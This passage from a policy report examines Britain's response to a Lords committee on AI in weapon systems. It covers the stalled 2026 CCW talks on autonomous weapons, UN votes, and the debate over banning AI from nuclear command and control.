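| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared |

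Few delegates seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. The phrase was an attempt to keep the word "protocol" while promising less than a protocol would.

Russia objected to the last two items, "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian attributed the collapse to Russia, while the Swissinfo report that Ziegler reproduces named the United States among the opponents of a mandate for a binding ban. Løvold held both countries responsible. Walker's complaint about Russia was thus well supported, though in 2023 he had not mentioned the United States as an obstacle.

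The change of noun probably did more damage than the change of verb, which has attracted the most attention. By two o'clock on Saturday morning the text was no longer a mandate for a treaty, even though it still contained "negotiate", because "an instrument" could be anything. The committee had also used the word "instrument", which in 2023 had helped to bring supporters and opponents of a treaty together. In 2026 it was the word left after Russia had refused everything firmer.

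The talks on a treaty mandate broke down just before five o'clock. Bot Mutiny quotes the Guardian, which gives the same final wording, "to elaborate by consensus", and says the resulting instrument "may not carry any legal obligations". The final wording no longer included the commitment to a binding protocol by 2028. If states produce a text, they will still need consensus at a later CCW meeting to make it a protocol, so Russia and the United States each keep a veto.

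The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the proceedings, called the mandate "a significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. The mandate is a small advance on the one from 2023, under which the GGE was to formulate elements of an instrument. States are now to work out the instrument itself, but they are no closer than they were three years ago to agreeing whether it will be binding.

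### Counting the states in favour

Reports of the conference differ on how many states favour a treaty. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Swissinfo wrote that nearly 100 states favoured negotiating a binding ban, and the Guardian wrote that more than 100 had been pushing for new law. These small differences probably come from when each count was made and what it measured. Worldwide totals can be higher still, because the UN has 193 members and only 128 states belong to the CCW.

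According to the campaign's figure, about three-quarters of the CCW's parties wanted a binding instrument. The CCW decides by consensus, so they could not adopt one, although they would easily have won a majority vote. Hamilton's prediction that nothing would happen has so far been nearly right.

The government's prediction that adversaries would use legal instruments to constrain countries like Britain has held up less well. Russia, the adversary it had named, spent the week resisting such an instrument. This suggests that Russia saw more to lose than to gain from binding rules, but it does not prove that Russia would obey a treaty or that Britain would be safer with one.

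Løvold concluded that states serious about regulating these weapons would have to go outside the CCW. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said the outcome cast doubt on whether the present framework was viable. The committee had asked for a swift and effective agreement without saying whether speed or effectiveness mattered more. Supporters could probably agree a treaty faster elsewhere, but without Russia and the United States it would not bind two of the countries best able to build the weapons.

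## What British leadership would mean, including a ban on AI in nuclear command

The committee asked Britain to lead efforts to reach an early agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, set standards for building and using them, and ban AI in nuclear command. It did not specify in its recommendations what leading would involve, so ministers could easily reply that Britain was already doing it.

### Standards at home and among allies

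In recommendation 26, the committee asked how the government would implement the six-state draft articles and the Ministry of Defence's ethical principles in Britain. Britain has a better chance of persuading other countries to accept a rule if it already follows that rule itself.

The UK Government said it "entirely agrees" with this recommendation and the next. To put the ethical principles into practice, it said it would soon publish *Dependable AI in Defence*, a manual for all the armed forces on who is accountable for an AI system and how to report on it. Ministers did not explain how they would implement the draft articles, although they had cited them a few paragraphs earlier as evidence of their work abroad.

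In recommendation 27, the committee wanted Britain to set standards for every stage of a weapon's life. The government said that the Ministry of Defence tests each system and trains its operators before use. During use, commanders set limits and monitor performance, and afterwards they investigate and update. How closely people are involved depends on the context, so a fast air-defence system might operate with more autonomy than a weapon in a city. This is a sensible way to run an armed force, but it makes a weak international standard, because a government can call almost any degree of control appropriate to the context.

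The government also listed its work with other countries. Britain had played "a prominent role" in a summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023, which drew high-level representatives from 100 countries. It was a founding member of the AI Partnership for Defense, a group of 16 "likeminded nations", and had helped write NATO's AI strategy. A NATO board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI with British support.

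Drone Wars UK, in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), objected that countries that already agree with Britain are easy to convince, and that Britain had made no effort with the others. The second objection is overstated, since Britain negotiates with Russia in the GGE. But most of the list does concern allies, and the Netherlands and South Korea hosted the Hague summit.

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park a month before the committee reported. According to Hansard, Lord Lisvane called it "a welcome initiative" but pointed out that it did not cover defence. Baroness Hodgson hoped that future summits would discuss weapons.

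### The case for keeping AI out of nuclear command

The committee wanted the government to lead international efforts to ban AI from nuclear command, control and communications. This proposal, Recommendation 19, is the committee's clearest call to prohibit a use of AI.

Lisvane set out the possible benefits and risks of AI in nuclear command when he opened the Lords debate in April 2024. Machine learning could help early-warning systems detect an attack, help analysts compare intelligence from different sources, and protect command systems against cyberattack. But AI would also leave leaders less time to decide, and it could spur an arms race or make a state more likely to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. An enemy could hack the software or poison its training data, and officials could mistake a statistical correlation in its output for fact.

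The last danger is especially serious in nuclear command. A model may flag a sensor pattern as resembling a missile launch, but nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack to train it on. Whoever reads the output has to know how little the resemblance proves, and may have only minutes to think about it.

James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 15 June 2023 that an American president would have about 30 minutes to respond to a Russian intercontinental missile, and perhaps 15 if a submarine had fired it. Both supporters and opponents of a ban on AI in nuclear command can use these figures. Software that sorts the incoming data faster might leave the president more time to think, but it might also lead every nuclear power to expect faster decisions from the others.

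In the debate, the Earl of Erroll recalled a false alarm in which faulty sensors had nearly led to nuclear war. He thought AI might have caught the mistake sooner, or "might have done the opposite".

Christopher King, who headed the UN disarmament office's branch for weapons of mass destruction, gave evidence with Johnson. He thought it extremely dangerous to use AI in "dead hands", systems that leaders authorise in advance to launch without their involvement. He also warned that attackers could use AI against nuclear command, for instance by faking a strike on an early-warning system. A state that thinks it is about to lose control of its weapons may feel it must use them first.

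King's second warning exposes a weakness in recommendation 19. A complete ban would stop governments from using AI to defend their nuclear networks, which Lisvane had counted as one of its benefits, while hackers would go on using it. King also wanted any agreement to prohibit interference with nuclear command, but the committee did not add this to its recommendation.

### "No AI" and "human political control"

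The UK Government did not accept the ban. It repeated its pledge to keep "human political control" of British nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and said it was encouraging other nuclear states to promise the same.

The pledge is much narrower than the ban. If a machine-learning system studied satellite data and reported incoming missiles, and the prime minister then ordered a launch, the government would have kept its pledge because an elected politician made the decision. The committee's ban would have prohibited using the system.

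Most of the dangers on Lisvane's list concern what leaders are told and how quickly, so the pledge does little about them. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* makes the same criticism of promises that cover only the launch decision, because AI elsewhere in the system may give leaders false confidence in the information that shapes their view of events. King had told the Lords that human control over launch was not enough unless the information was accurate and leaders had as long as possible to decide.

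Lisvane was not consistent about how much to ban. When the report came out, he told Army Technology that intelligence gathered with AI "may feed into political and military decisions", and that the committee objected to handing nuclear decisions over to AI. That is close to the government's position. Yet in the Lords he complained that ministers "do not commit to removing AI entirely". Removing it entirely would also go further than recommendation 19, which asked Britain to lead efforts towards an international ban but did not ask it to give up the technology first.

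Johnson discussed a bill in the US Congress that would deny funds to any automated system able to launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. Its sponsors hoped that Russia and China would make similar commitments. Opponents replied that a country that rules out AI before negotiating has nothing left to offer in return, and Johnson found this argument persuasive. His suggestions included a ban on autonomous launch, a ban on attacks against nuclear command, and reliability standards with backups and fail-safes.

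Later specialist work also tends to favour limits over a complete ban. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies possible benefits in tasks such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, and puts meaningful human control of nuclear decisions first among its five principles. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) cautions that many of the risks and benefits are closely connected. Speed, for example, helps analysts but also puts pressure on leaders to decide quickly.

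A complete ban would also be nearly impossible to check. Inspectors can measure fissile material, but software is easy to hide and change, and states keep these systems secret. King accepted that an agreement might be impossible to verify or enforce. He still thought one was worth attempting, because even a non-binding promise could build confidence if every nuclear state made it. He suggested working through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though he was not very hopeful.

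The committee was right that the government's pledge leaves out most of the problem, but the committee's own ban is too broad. A narrower ban on using AI to tell leaders whether an attack is under way would have met many of Lisvane's concerns while still allowing AI in maintenance and cyber defence. It would still have sacrificed any improvement AI might bring to early warning.

### The vote against human control

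The Earl of Minto, answering for the government in the debate, called on all other nuclear states to match Britain's commitment to human political control of nuclear weapons. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Their agreement is not binding, and the Arms Control Association found it encouraging but incomplete.

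In autumn 2025 Mexico and other countries took the issue of AI in nuclear command to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). Their resolution demanded that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained". The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions.

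Britain voted against the text, along with five other nuclear-armed states: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The remaining three, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it.

This vote is hard to reconcile with Minto's appeal 18 months earlier, even though Labour had replaced the Conservatives in between. The resolution's demand for human control is much closer to Britain's pledge than to the Lords committee's ban. The government may have objected to the reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, or to a UN demand about systems it keeps secret. Whatever the reason, Britain weakened its case for asking other countries to promise human control by voting against a resolution that demands it.

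British secrecy also makes leadership harder. Lord West, a Labour peer, asked what work was under way on integrating AI into nuclear command and whether the government had commissioned research on the risks. Lord Coaker, a defence minister, replied that only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons and that ministers do not discuss the details of command and control. The Canary quotes him as adding that research on the risks of AI in "sensitive applications" was under way. Parliament therefore cannot tell whether Britain already uses AI in nuclear command, which the committee wanted to prohibit.

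### Britain's record on autonomous weapons

On 8 June 2023, Lord Clement-Jones asked three witnesses how far Britain led the international discussion. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that Britain could lead if it chose to, but that it tended "to just go with what the United States says". He said he often saw the British and American delegations "huddled in a corner". Ministers' standard answer was that Britain would not develop autonomous weapons and so did not need a prohibition. Sharkey called this "extremely blinkered", because it did nothing about countries that would develop them.

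Richard Moyes of Stop Killer Robots found British officials thoughtful and good to work with, but he thought political leadership was missing. He supported the goal, set out in government strategy papers, of putting Britain at the forefront of international rule-making, but he did not see ministers building partnerships to achieve it. He proposed judging Britain by whether it backed the coming UN General Assembly resolution and encouraged others to join, or tried to keep the subject in Geneva.

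That September, Article 36, Moyes's organisation, wanted Britain to go further by co-sponsoring the resolution as well as voting for it, and by joining the Austrian-led group of states working on the issue in the Assembly.

Britain voted for the resolution in November 2023, as Drone Wars UK noted, which met the easier part of Moyes's test. It did less well on the rest, because three months later, when the government listed its initiatives on lethal autonomous weapons for the Lords, it left out the resolution and again called the GGE the best forum.

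The Assembly has kept the subject on its agenda since that first resolution, as Stop Killer Robots (2023) had hoped. In November 2024 the First Committee approved a second resolution by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The resolution provided for talks in New York in 2025, the first open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024).

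A third resolution followed in November 2025, by 156 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) describes it as a call for the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument with a view to negotiations. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). With majorities this large, voting in favour no longer showed much leadership.

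The change of government made little difference to what ministers said about a treaty. In October 2024 Lord Browne, who had sat on the committee, asked whether Britain supported one. Coaker replied, without saying yes or no, that Britain had joined the consensus on the GGE's 2023 mandate and would work "constructively and proactively" to fulfil it (UK Defence Journal, 2024). The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for the armed forces to make much greater use of AI and autonomy.

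Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) ranks Britain about ninth by number of interventions among the 49 countries that spoke at the March 2026 session in Geneva. Russia spoke most often, so the number of speeches is a poor measure of leadership.

Other states took most of the initiative. The Netherlands chaired the GGE and produced the rolling text. Brazil spoke in September 2026 for 47 countries that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by then 76 states had taken that position in one form or another. Austria led the work on the first Assembly resolution, and Mexico proposed the one on nuclear command. Britain's main contribution was a serious proposal, the six-state draft of 2023. The November 2026 conference ended without a treaty mandate, and in his account of it Løvold does not mention Britain among the states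 that pushed for one or those that blocked it.

Some peers kept pressing the government. In June 2026 the Conservative peer Baroness Helic asked what it was doing to build international controls. UK Defence Journal's *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment, peer warns* (2026) reports her warning that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, are cheap and hard to contain.

### Verdicts on the government's response

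In April 2024 Lisvane told the House that he gave the government's reply "two cheers so far" and found it "of constructive intent". He welcomed six points, including its commitment to human accountability throughout a weapon's life, its willingness to license the operators of military AI, and its review of the ministry's ethics panel. He criticised the lack of a definition of autonomous weapons, the refusal to commit to an international instrument, and the response on banning AI in nuclear command. He also thought ministers had accepted the principle of accountability to Parliament without showing how it would work.

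Lord Mitchell, another member of the committee, called the government's reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong" and said the government had accepted little of the report. He also complained that ministers had ignored his call for a formal mechanism to keep the report up to date.

Drone Wars UK welcomed the promised manual and the ministry's recognition that AI weapons need rigorous testing, but thought the government's reply merely described what it already planned to do, and called it "a public relations document". Before the committee reported, Article 36 had said the government should admit that a binding treaty would be the most effective way forward, which ministers did not do.

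Drone Wars UK was largely right about the international recommendations. The government accepted recommendations 26 and 27, where it could cite work already under way, and declined 19 and 25, which would have committed it to something new. The reply did lead to some domestic change. By the time of the debate, the ministry had published the minutes of all six meetings of its ethics panel, and the panel's membership and terms of reference.
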